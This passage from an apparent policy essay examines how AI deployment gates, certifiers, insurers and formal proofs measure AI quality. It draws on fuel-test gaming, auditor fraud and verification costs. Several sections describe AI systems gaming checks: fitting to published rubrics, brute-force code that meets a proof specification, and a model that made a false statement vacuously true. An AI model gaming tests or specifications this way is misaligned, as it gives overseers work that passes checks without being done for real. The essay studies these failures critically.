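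If laboratories were improving test scores at the expense of everything else, the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval should grow as models improve. METR's estimates suggest that approval rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, among models that led the field at release. Several of the newer models also wrote better code by the maintainers' standards. These results are good evidence that tests miss some aspects of code quality, but they only weakly support the claim that training on tests makes those aspects worse.

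Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. A gate that reused such tests would push developers toward imitating the original programmer's solution, even if a better one existed.

The AI company Cognition has tried to write down more of what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that over 20 maintainers built for their own projects. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would insist on before accepting it. Besides running the usual tests, the graders check whether the AI changed files it had no reason to touch. They also run the AI's own tests on the original, faulty code, where those tests should fail.

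One task asks for a function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and an older method for the remaining lines. The program's output was correct, but if a programmer later redirected the warnings, part of the message would have gone to the wrong place. The solution would have passed ordinary tests, but it failed the maintainer's rubric.

At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 51.8 percent on the full set and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so the work that went into the rubrics is more lasting evidence. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. They wrote criteria for 150 particular changes, and another project would need its own.

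Such a rubric may also reflect one maintainer's taste rather than a shared standard. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had previously accepted. Some of that disagreement may come from the artificial setting, since the reviewers couldn't run their usual automatic checks. But if two maintainers would write different rubrics for the same change, a gate that adopted one would create a new standard.

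### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

AI developers have trained on rubrics for only a few years. Carmakers have designed cars to do well on a fuel economy test for much longer, and researchers can compare the test results with how much fuel drivers buy.

In the old European test, a professional driver drove a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed series of speeds. The results appeared on consumer labels for about a decade before any European policy on carbon emissions depended on them. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average emissions of the cars each company sold, and many countries began to tie car taxes to the same test. Carmakers would have faced an average fine of 1,250 euros per car if they had changed nothing.

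*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compared official fuel-consumption ratings with the fuel purchases of about 266,000 Dutch drivers. Fuel use on the road exceeded the rating by about 12 percent for the oldest cars in the data and by almost 55 percent for cars released in 2014. With a 55 percent gap, a car rated at 3.8 liters per 100 kilometers used about 5.9.

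The gap rose at every major carmaker, and it remained large after Reynaert and Sallee accounted for car type, season, distance driven and vehicle age. Most of the drivers had company cars and may have driven differently from other people, but that would explain the rise only if their habits had changed over the same years. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the improvement in official ratings after the policy began was false.

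Carmakers could do this without breaking the rules. They paid the companies that ran the tests, and the procedure let testers tape over the car's seams, take off a side mirror and put extra air in the tires. Engineers could also tune an engine for exactly the speeds in the test. Volkswagen did break the law, in a separate scandal over nitrogen oxides. Its software detected when the car was being officially tested and reduced emissions until the test was over.

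Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that buyers gained on balance from the gaming, even when they believed the false ratings and paid for more fuel than the label suggested. To meet the limit honestly, a carmaker would have had to change its prices so that more people bought efficient models they liked less. Gaming the test avoided this, and in the simulations the benefit to buyers from better prices was about ten times as large as the harm from bad information. Reynaert and Sallee kept this conclusion in the version they published in 2021.

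The harm fell on the people affected by the emissions. At $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, the difference between the apparent and real reductions was worth $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. When Reynaert and Sallee removed the emissions policy from their simulation, gaming raised the carmakers' profits and hurt buyers.

For AI, this suggests that users' incentive to report a gamed test depends on whom the gate protects. If the gate exists to stop a model from helping its users attack other people's computers, those users may benefit when the developer games the test, and they have no reason to report it. The hospital would be harmed directly by a model that had learned to pass the test but reviewed contracts badly, though it might not discover the problem for years.

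Strict enforcement may limit gaming. The International Council on Clean Transportation found in *From Laboratory to Road International* (2017) that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption grew most in the EU and comparatively little in the United States. American regulators could fine companies that misstated fuel economy, while the EU had no central authority that could impose fines or order recalls. The two markets also differed in their cars and test procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines.

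### How to tell codification from substitution

Written criteria have improved many fields. Experts forget things, and a list makes them more consistent. In 2009, researchers reported that the death rate after surgery had fallen from 1.5 to 0.8 percent in eight hospitals that adopted a World Health Organization checklist. But researchers found no significant fall in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals that had to report publicly how often they used such a checklist. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. Some hospitals may also have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

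A regulator could keep some criteria hidden to check whether a product has improved at a task or has only been fitted to the published criteria. Suppose lawyers write 20 criteria for contract reviews and publish 15 of them, and a product initially scores 60 percent on both the published and the hidden criteria. After a year, its score on the published criteria has risen to 90 percent. If its score on the hidden criteria has risen to 85 percent, the developer has probably made the product better at reviewing contracts. If that score is still 60 percent, the developer has mostly fitted the product to the published list.

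*Rubric Dropout* (2026) does something similar with graders. Every 20 training steps, it has the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family score the same answers to unfamiliar questions, and it tracks whether the gap between their scores grows. Hidden checks lose their value once developers learn them, so someone must keep writing new ones. Cognition doesn't publish its FrontierCode tasks, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the newer version gives a score of zero to a model that finds the solution online.

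If the same lawyers write the hidden criteria and the rest of the list, they will probably overlook the same things in both. Experts who have never seen the rubric can find such omissions. The regulator could show them pairs of contract reviews and ask which they would rather give a client. If the product's rubric score rises while these experts increasingly prefer its older reviews, as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did without the rubric, the rubric has become a poor measure of quality. The regulator should use several experts and include some human work for comparison. Without the 68 percent human baseline, METR would have put the gap at 35 percentage points instead of 24.

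Later outcomes are the most direct test, and for software they can appear within weeks. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026) followed changes that popular open-source projects had already accepted. Within 30 days, 3.68 percent of the AI-written changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34 percent of the human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI-written changes (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The data end in mid-2025, so they describe older agents.

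These fix rates are low, although METR's maintainers would have refused about half of the AI code that passed its tests. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 accepted AI bug fixes with software that detects quality problems, and concluded that acceptance was not a reliable sign of good code. The fix rates are presumably low partly because maintainers had already rejected many of the worst changes. Bad style also rarely forces a repair within a month, even if it makes the next year's work harder, so the length of the follow-up affects what an outcome test can find. For example, a hospital might not learn what its contract was worth until the supplier lost some data.

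The European Union now collects data on how much fuel cars use on the road. It began replacing its old laboratory test with a new one in 2017, and new cars have had to record their own fuel consumption since 2021. In 2024 the European Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars from 2021 emitted about 20 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new test. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because drivers charged them much less often than regulators had assumed.

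## Who writes the standard, who certifies and who insures

European carmakers paid the companies that ran their fuel tests, so those companies had little reason to disappoint them. The people who write the standard for an AI deployment gate, certify products against it or insure them would also have their own interests. They could change which products pass, and therefore which research is profitable, even if the products stayed the same.

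### Used cars and minimum standards

The economic case for quality standards begins with buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this can stop trade altogether. In Akerlof's example, restated here in dollars, owners value their used cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, with every value equally common. Buyers value each car at 50 percent more than its owner does, so every car should sell. But only the owners know what their cars are worth. At a price of $2,000, all of them would sell, and the average car would be worth $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody would offer $2,000. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars keep them, and the average car for sale is worth only $1,125 to a buyer. Whatever the price, the average car for sale is worth only three quarters of it to a buyer, so no car sells.

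Suppose an inspector bans every car worth less than $667 to its owner. At a price of $2,000, the average car for sale is worth $1,333 to its owner and $2,000 to a buyer, so all the remaining cars can sell. Buyers and sellers together gain about $44,000 for every 100 cars that existed before the ban. A minimum of $1,500 would also let the remaining cars sell, but only 25 of the 100 would remain, reducing the gain to about $22,000.

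*Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (Leland, 1979) found that minimum standards can make people better off in markets like this one, but that a profession setting its own standard will probably set it too high. The used cars show how that could happen. If buyers compete for the cars, the higher minimum raises the price from $2,000 to about $2,600. The owner of an $1,800 car then gains about $800 by selling it, compared with $200 under the lower minimum, so they will vote for the higher one.

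The inspector could also publish each car's value and ban nothing. All 100 cars would then sell, for a total gain of $50,000, because a bad car is still worth buying at the right price. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland accepts that certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps.

In AI, the companies with the most to gain from a high minimum standard are those that already meet it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on independent verification as a key part of AI governance. Leland's result is a reason to look closely at the standards they ask for, but it isn't evidence that they want excessive ones. A company whose models might fail would want a lower minimum. A company that leads in code might prefer a standard that requires passing tests, whether or not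 tests are the best measure of what customers need.

### Early standards and uncertain markets

Standards can widen markets as well as exclude bad products. If every laboratory recorded its AI agents' actions in the same format, any verifier could examine any agent, and a small company that made checking tools could sell them to the whole industry. The Innovation Research Caucus' *Standards and Innovation* (2025), a review of the evidence, credits standards with reducing uncertainty, making products work together and creating economies of scale. It also finds that they can lock an industry into one technological path and weaken the incentive to attempt risky breakthroughs.

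The shared format could cause this kind of lock-in. Suppose it leaves out how confident the agent was at each step, and somebody later invents a better check that needs this information. Laboratories won't record it until verifiers ask for it, and verifiers won't buy the new tool until laboratories record it. *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation* (Foucart and Li) argues that standards can speed the spread of a technology but also keep it in use too long, because they discourage investment in its successor. The first AI standards will probably rely on existing checks, mostly test suites and answer keys, so lock-in would favor the fields that have them.

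Whether companies or governments should write the rules may depend on how uncertain the market is. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) uses a survey of German companies to compare formal standards with regulation. It measures innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a company gets for what it spends. In markets with low uncertainty, formal standards were associated with lower efficiency and regulation with higher efficiency. In highly uncertain markets, the pattern reversed.

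Blind and colleagues explain these opposite effects by two problems. Regulators know less than companies, and companies can capture the rule-making process. In a stable market, a company can work out which wording would hurt its rivals, while the regulator has had time to learn the technology. In an uncertain market, the regulator is more likely to require the wrong thing, and companies can't yet tell which wording would favor them.

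AI is a very uncertain market, so this result favors technical committees over detailed statutes, at least for now. But the survey covered German companies in general, and companies that rely on standards may differ from others in ways that also affect their innovation. A verification gate would often combine the two, since a law would require a certificate and a committee would decide what the certificate means. The study also measured how efficiently companies innovate, so it provides little evidence about which products they choose to develop.

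### A certifier that reveals almost nothing

A company that certifies products against a standard can make more money by telling buyers less. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether a product exceeds some minimum.

Suppose products are worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, with every value equally common, and only the sellers know what each product is worth. The certifier offers to certify every product for a fee just under 50. Buyers pay 50 for a certified product, since that is the average value. They assume that an uncertified product is worthless and offer nothing for it. Every seller therefore pays the fee, the certifier keeps almost all the money buyers spend, and buyers learn nothing about which products are good. If the certifier published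 exact values instead, it would earn at most an average of 12.5 per product, by charging a fee of 25 that only the better half of the sellers would pay.

This result depends on there being only one certifier, on buyers assuming the worst about uncertified products, and on quality being fixed before the certifier arrives. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that if producers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to improve. Albano and Lizzeri (1997), in *A monopolistic market for certification*, found that the amount a certifier discloses strongly affects the quality producers choose. AI laboratories can improve their products, so the extreme result doesn't directly apply to them.

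*Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods, typically give a pass or fail and keep the exact results confidential. They can have an innocent reason for this, since exact grades drive away sellers who expect a mediocre one. But customers who see only that an AI product passed can't tell which abilities the verifier examined.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

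Competition between certifiers creates a different problem if companies can choose who checks them. The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports.

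Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They randomly chose about half for a two-year treatment with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
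- A central fund paid every auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000, less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to remeasure a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

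Near the end, the researchers had the engineers remeasure pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors had put 73 percent of factories between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

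The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the treatment group, so better auditors joining the program can't explain the result. But some false reporting remained. Auditors placed 39 percent of the treated factories just under the particle limit, while the engineers found 14 percent in that range.

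Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

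The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every treated factory got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, an auditor with generous fixed pay could still take a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings.

### Developers who choose their verifiers

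Most proposals for private AI verification resemble Gujarat's old system. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. This is true of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Supporters reply that the license keeps verifiers honest. Fathom praises the bill for holding both the companies and their verifiers accountable to a public standard. But Gujarat could also revoke auditors' licenses, and they filed false reports anyway. A license is a much better safeguard if someone regularly repeats a sample of the verifier's checks.

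In a formal field, a second verifier can easily repeat the checks by running the same proof checker or test suite, and should get the same answer. Checks on legal advice are much harder to repeat. If one verifier approves an AI legal adviser and a second rejects it, the first may have been lenient to please its client, or the two may disagree as competent lawyers do. Developers will therefore find it easiest to shop for a lenient verifier in fields that rely on judgment.

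Lenient verification could reverse part of the tilt toward formal fields that a gate would otherwise create. In the invented laboratory, the gate passed 40 percent of judgment-heavy products, and the formal field received 73 percent of the research budget. If lenient verifiers raised that pass rate to 70 percent, the formal field's share would fall to 47 percent. The laboratory would do more research on legal advice, but partly because bad advice could now pass. Assigning verifiers at random and rechecking their work would make certificates more trustworthy and probably push research back toward mathematics and code.

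The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who pays them and who rechecks their work, but weaker evidence about how well the same remedy would work for AI. Its auditors all measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so any of them could audit any factory. AI verifiers may each have their own tests and expertise, and random assignment could send a medical product to a cybersecurity specialist. A central fund that paid verifiers but let a regulator match them to products would keep some of the benefit.

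### What insurers exclude and what they cover

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the hired verifier with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous product would have to pay for the harm, so it would have a reason to check carefully. Insurers have helped set safety standards before. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and governments later adopted its codes into law.

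So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of American AI deployment. That claim is premature, since CSIS also says that most existing policies still cover AI and that the exclusions would take effect as companies renew their policies.

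*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions that many insurers want to use. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Of the other two, one applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the other only to injuries and damage from a company's products or completed work. None depends on how easily anyone can check the AI's output, so exclusions like these could reduce the return on AI research in general without moving much of it toward formal fields.

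Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the wording of the new exclusions. If an engineer asks a chatbot for a formula and a balcony later collapses, for example, it may be unclear whether the injury arose out of AI. General liability policies of this kind usually don't cover bad professional advice anyway, but Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through professional policies too.

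A few insurers sell AI cover. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says the market is small enough to name all the first sellers. Munich Re has sold AI cover since 2018 and pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold. Armilla has evaluated over 500 AI systems to decide what to cover and requires continuing assessments of the models it insures, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies a product against its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, before insuring it.

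AIUC therefore helps write the standard, certifies products and arranges the insurance. That looks like a conflict of interest, but it could make the certificates more reliable, because insurance claims would expose careless certification. How well this works depends on who bears the losses. Armilla and AIUC sell through Lloyd's of London as coverholders, which issue policies on behalf of insurers that put up the capital. A coverholder that earns mainly commission has less reason to be strict than an insurer that pays claims with its own money.

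CSIS reports a maximum of $25 million to $50 million per customer for specialist AI cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The head of Testudo, which began selling AI cover in January 2026, told S&P Global that the market is a "fairly unique niche". In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. This evidence describes what insurers offer better than what companies buy, but all of it suggests that insurers so far check few AI developers.

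### A premium instead of a ban

An insurer can price the risk of bad answers without knowing whether any particular answer is right. Suppose an AI adviser helps 10,000 clients with small, unrelated lawsuits, and 2 percent of them later win $60,000 each in claims over bad advice. The insurer expects 200 claims, give or take about 14, at a total cost of $12 million, or $1,200 per client. It can charge $1,600 per client and make a profit. If the advice is worth $3,000 to each client, the product stays on the market, although a gate that required proof of each answer would have blocked it.

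The effect on research is also milder. Suppose that insurance in the invented laboratory costs 25 percent of the value of a judgment-heavy success and 5 percent of the value of a formal one, with no waiting and no rejections. The formal share of the budget then rises from 20 to 29 percent, compared with 73 percent under the gate. But if insurers refuse to cover judgment-heavy products at any price, and customers won't buy without insurance, the refusal acts as a ban and the formal share rises to 100 percent.

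For an insurer, the important distinction is therefore between losses it can estimate and losses it can't, which is different from the distinction between formal and judgment-heavy fields. An encryption library with a valid proof might be uninsurable if most banks used it, because one mistake in the specification could harm all of them at once. The legal adviser is insurable only as long as its mistakes are independent. If a faulty update caused it to give half the clients bad advice and all of them won compensation, the claims would reach $300 million, six times the largest specialist limit.

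CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry group, that judged generative AI against nine standard conditions for an insurable risk. The technology failed three outright because nobody could reliably estimate the largest possible loss or how often losses would occur, and insurers knew much less than their customers about how those customers used AI. CSIS considers this last problem the most fundamental.

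Akerlof described the same problem in health insurance for older people. Suppose half of AI developers are careful and each cause $20,000 in claims a year, and half are careless and each cause $100,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge at least the average of $60,000. If careful developers will pay only $30,000, they drop out, and the premium rises to $100,000. A trustworthy certificate would let the insurer offer careful developers a policy for a little over $20,000, so they would pay up to $10,000 for the certificate even if no law required it.

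Insurers also need a record of past losses, and the first one may steer developers in an unexpected direction. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI rarely appear. Premiums based on such data would reward a developer for licensing its training material or blocking fake images of real people, but would give it little reason to improve legal advice, since clients can rarely prove a loss from bad advice. Insurers have an interest in preventing harm only if they expect to pay claims for it, and only up to the policy's limit.

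### Purchasing rules and payment by result

Large customers can create a gate by refusing to buy uncertified products, as American federal agencies do with encryption. Public buyers have a particular reason to prefer criteria they can document, because a losing bidder may challenge their decision. A certificate is easier to defend than an official's opinion that one AI tutor explains things better than another. Public buyers could therefore favor checkable qualities even when they care more about qualities that are harder to check.

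*Innovation and standardization as drivers of companies' success in public procurement* (Blind, Pohlisch and Rainville, 2020) found that German companies involved in writing standards were more successful at winning public contracts, as were companies with successful new products. Such companies may be better run in general, so the finding doesn't prove that helping to write standards wins contracts. It does suggest that procurement can reward companies for this work without shutting out innovative firms.

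Buyers can also start requiring a certificate for purchases it was never meant to cover. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* suggests that banks and other regulated companies may treat the voluntary federal tests as something close to a seal of inspection. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* that voluntary review could become a gate in practice. Those tests measure hacking ability, so a bank that required them when buying an AI to assess loans would learn almost nothing about how well the AI did that job.

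Customers can avoid certificates by paying only for confirmed results. In 2023 the software company Intercom began charging 99 cents for each customer question that its AI agent resolved. A question counted as resolved if the customer said so or left without asking for more help, so one who gave up in frustration could count as a success. As under a gate, the developer's expected income depends on the share of results that the customer confirms and how long confirmation takes, which are the pass rate and the lag in the payoff model. But the two sides can agree on a higher price to make up for a low pass rate or a long wait, which they can't do under a fixed gate.

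Lawyers already work this way in a field where nobody can check the advice. Many American lawyers take a third of whatever the client wins and nothing if the client loses. Suppose the client with the $200,000 offer has such a lawyer, who would also pay the $80,000 cost of a trial. With a 55 percent chance of winning $600,000, a trial is worth $220,000 to the client after the lawyer's share, compared with about $133,000 from settling. But the lawyer would expect to make only $30,000 from a trial and about $67,000 from a settlement. An AI company paid on the same terms would have the same reason to train its model to recommend settling.

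## Whether a gate makes verification cheaper

Certifiers, insurers and public buyers have to work with the checks that exist, but a gate also gives people a reason to invent better ones. A laboratory whose products are delayed by a slow, unreliable check would pay for a quicker and more accurate one. Economists call this induced innovation. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when an input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, and under a gate that input is verification.

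For the invented laboratory, a gate would reward better checks on judgment-heavy products more than better checks on formal ones. Under its gate, 40 percent of judgment-heavy products pass after two years, and the laboratory's best payoff is 10.6. A new check that recognized more of the good products, so that 80 percent passed after six months, would raise the payoff to 17.2 and cut the formal field's share of the budget from 73 to 28 percent. Perfecting the formal field's checks, so that every formal product passed immediately, would raise the payoff only to 11.4. Without a gate, neither improvement would earn the laboratory anything unless its customers wanted certificates.

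The reward for inventing a better check is therefore largest where checking is worst, which works against the original tilt toward capabilities that are easy to check. But a good check for legal advice is much harder to invent than a better proof checker. A laboratory that paid to develop such a check might also see its rivals use it for free, as a drug company would have if it had paid for the Framingham study.

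So far, companies seem to be investing mostly in formal verification. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Fonseca) lists several that have recently announced work on proving software or hardware correct, including Harmonic, SF-Tensor and &Truth. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports a surge of such start-ups and argues that the growing danger of cyberattacks has made proofs more valuable. This work shows that demand for assurance can attract inventors even when no law requires it, but AI was also making proofs much cheaper, so it's hard to say how much the demand contributed.

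### 200,000 lines of proof for one kernel

Proving software correct used to take a huge amount of work. In 2009, researchers finished proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do almost any kind of damage. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was itself 200,000 lines long, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel.

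The team's paper, *seL4*, reports that the proof took about 20 person-years, compared with two and a half for designing, writing and testing the kernel. That is nearly five hours of skilled work for each verified line. However, nine of the 20 years went into tools and libraries that could help with later proofs, and the team expected the proof of a similar kernel to take only six. Changes also took a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5 percent of the code but invalidated assumptions used throughout the proof, and reverifying the kernel took about a person-year.

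Trustworthy Systems later put the cost of verified, high-assurance software at $200 to $400 per line, compared with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at level 6 of Common Criteria. The group developed the cheaper method, so it isn't a neutral judge, but even by its estimate a million-line program would cost $200 million to $400 million.

### What a proof costs in 2026

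AI has sharply cut the cost of verification. The first large measurements of vericoding, in which AI writes both a program and its proof, were made in 2025 and found a 27 percent success rate in Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports 96.8 percent on the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, but that counts a program as proved if any of the models succeeded. The best single model proved 89 percent.

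Those were mostly small, separate programs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 whole software projects to write and verify in Lean. Together, the projects had 2,705 specifications, each stating one property, such as that a new bank account starts with a balance of zero. With a limit of 90 minutes per project, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87 percent of the specifications and fully completed 27 projects. Its total spending came to about $106 per completed project, or $1.21 per proved specification. These figures are rough because Ye and colleagues had to estimate more than half of the spending. Stronger models have appeared since.

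Other recent figures are similarly low. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes specifications for C programs and tries to prove that the programs meet them, at an average cost of $0.62 and 28 minutes per program. For comparison, the paper cites a project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying one parser. The $0.62 is an average over test programs, though, and might not be enough to verify a parser.

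In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) reports that AI agents wrote three pieces of security software with about 16 hours of human supervision and €150 in computing charges. For one of them, the only one compared, Philipp estimates that the supervision was 20 to 40 times cheaper than a junior developer's work on a comparable version. The proofs establish only that the programs won't fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading past the end of a list, whereas the seL4 proof established that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires.

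The largest projects also prove limited properties. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. The value of the work doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the proofs, since an AI may write a longer proof than necessary. *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) also criticizes researchers for comparing verified systems by their ratios of proof to code.

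A team of Claude agents wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the computing would have cost about $300,000 at list prices. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had received £1 million for a five-year project to do the same with human labor.

Making proofs easier to produce can strengthen a gate's tilt toward formal work as well as weaken it. If the invented gate required a proof for every formal product, the laboratory would spend 18 percent of its budget on the formal field when 27 percent of those products passed, and 73 percent when 95 percent passed. The tilt weakens only if checks for judgment-heavy work improve too, and proofs can't help with that unless somebody can write a specification for the work.

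### A sorting function that returns nothing

Even a sorting function needs a careful specification. Call the input list x and the output list y. The obvious requirement is that the output be in ascending order:

y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ

Given the numbers 3, 1, 3, a correct function returns 1, 3, 3. But the function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement too, and an AI could easily prove it. The second requirement, that every number v occur equally often in both lists, rules it out:

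count(v, y) = count(v, x)

The empty list now fails, since the input contains one 1 and the output contains none. If the author had required only that the same numbers appear in both lists, without counting them, the function could return 1, 3 and drop the duplicate. With both requirements, each input has exactly one correct output.

The function can still be useless in practice. It might try every possible order of the input until it finds a sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a computer that tried a billion per second could need 77 years.

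AI agents have done almost exactly this. One project in Ye and colleagues' benchmark finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs. The original program uses a fast but intricate method that takes 409 lines. Three of the four agents instead wrote 164 lines that compare every possible assignment. Such a program is much easier to prove correct, but far too slow for real use. The agents broke no rule, because the specification had no speed requirement.

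### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

Experts make mistakes in larger specifications too. While proving the first stage of *seL4*, the team made about 500 changes to its two levels of specification, around half of them because of bugs in the design or algorithms. Ye and colleagues reviewed all their specifications by hand, but AI agents still found 38 faulty ones. Two of these contradicted each other about how a decoder should treat an equals sign, so no program could satisfy both.

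A contradiction in a specification makes the proof impossible, which exposes the mistake, but a specification that is consistent but incomplete can go unnoticed because the proofs can still pass. One of Philipp's agents wrote software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and combined two ingredients of an encryption key in the wrong order. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order. The software connected to OpenSSH, an independent program, but the first encrypted message failed.

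Letting AI write the specification as well creates further problems. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a model that had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became true because no case could contradict it. The paper also cites a study in which 89.5 percent of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5 percent had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells verification services, so it benefits if specifications remain difficult, but Philipp reached a similar conclusion.

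People can still review far less than they would have to without a proof. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal with 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor works. People have to make sure those 26,000 lines are right, but they don't have to read the proof. Faults can also lie outside what the proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing a verified data-compression program revealed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

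Suppose a product's specification costs 10 and its proof costs 90. If proofs become 40 times cheaper, the total falls from 100 to about 12, and the specification accounts for more than 80 percent of it. The total would still be 10 if proofs were free.

Many judgment-heavy goals can't be formally specified, no matter how much effort goes into it. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define what the engine should do, but a good seat depends on taste and on who sits in it. The client with the $200,000 offer could use a formal rule, which is to settle if the offer exceeds the chance of winning times the award, minus the cost of a trial. A computer could prove that an AI applied this rule correctly, but the rule doesn't determine her chance of winning. Under the rule, she should settle if that chance is 40 percent and refuse if it is 55 percent,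 and either answer could come with a valid proof.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

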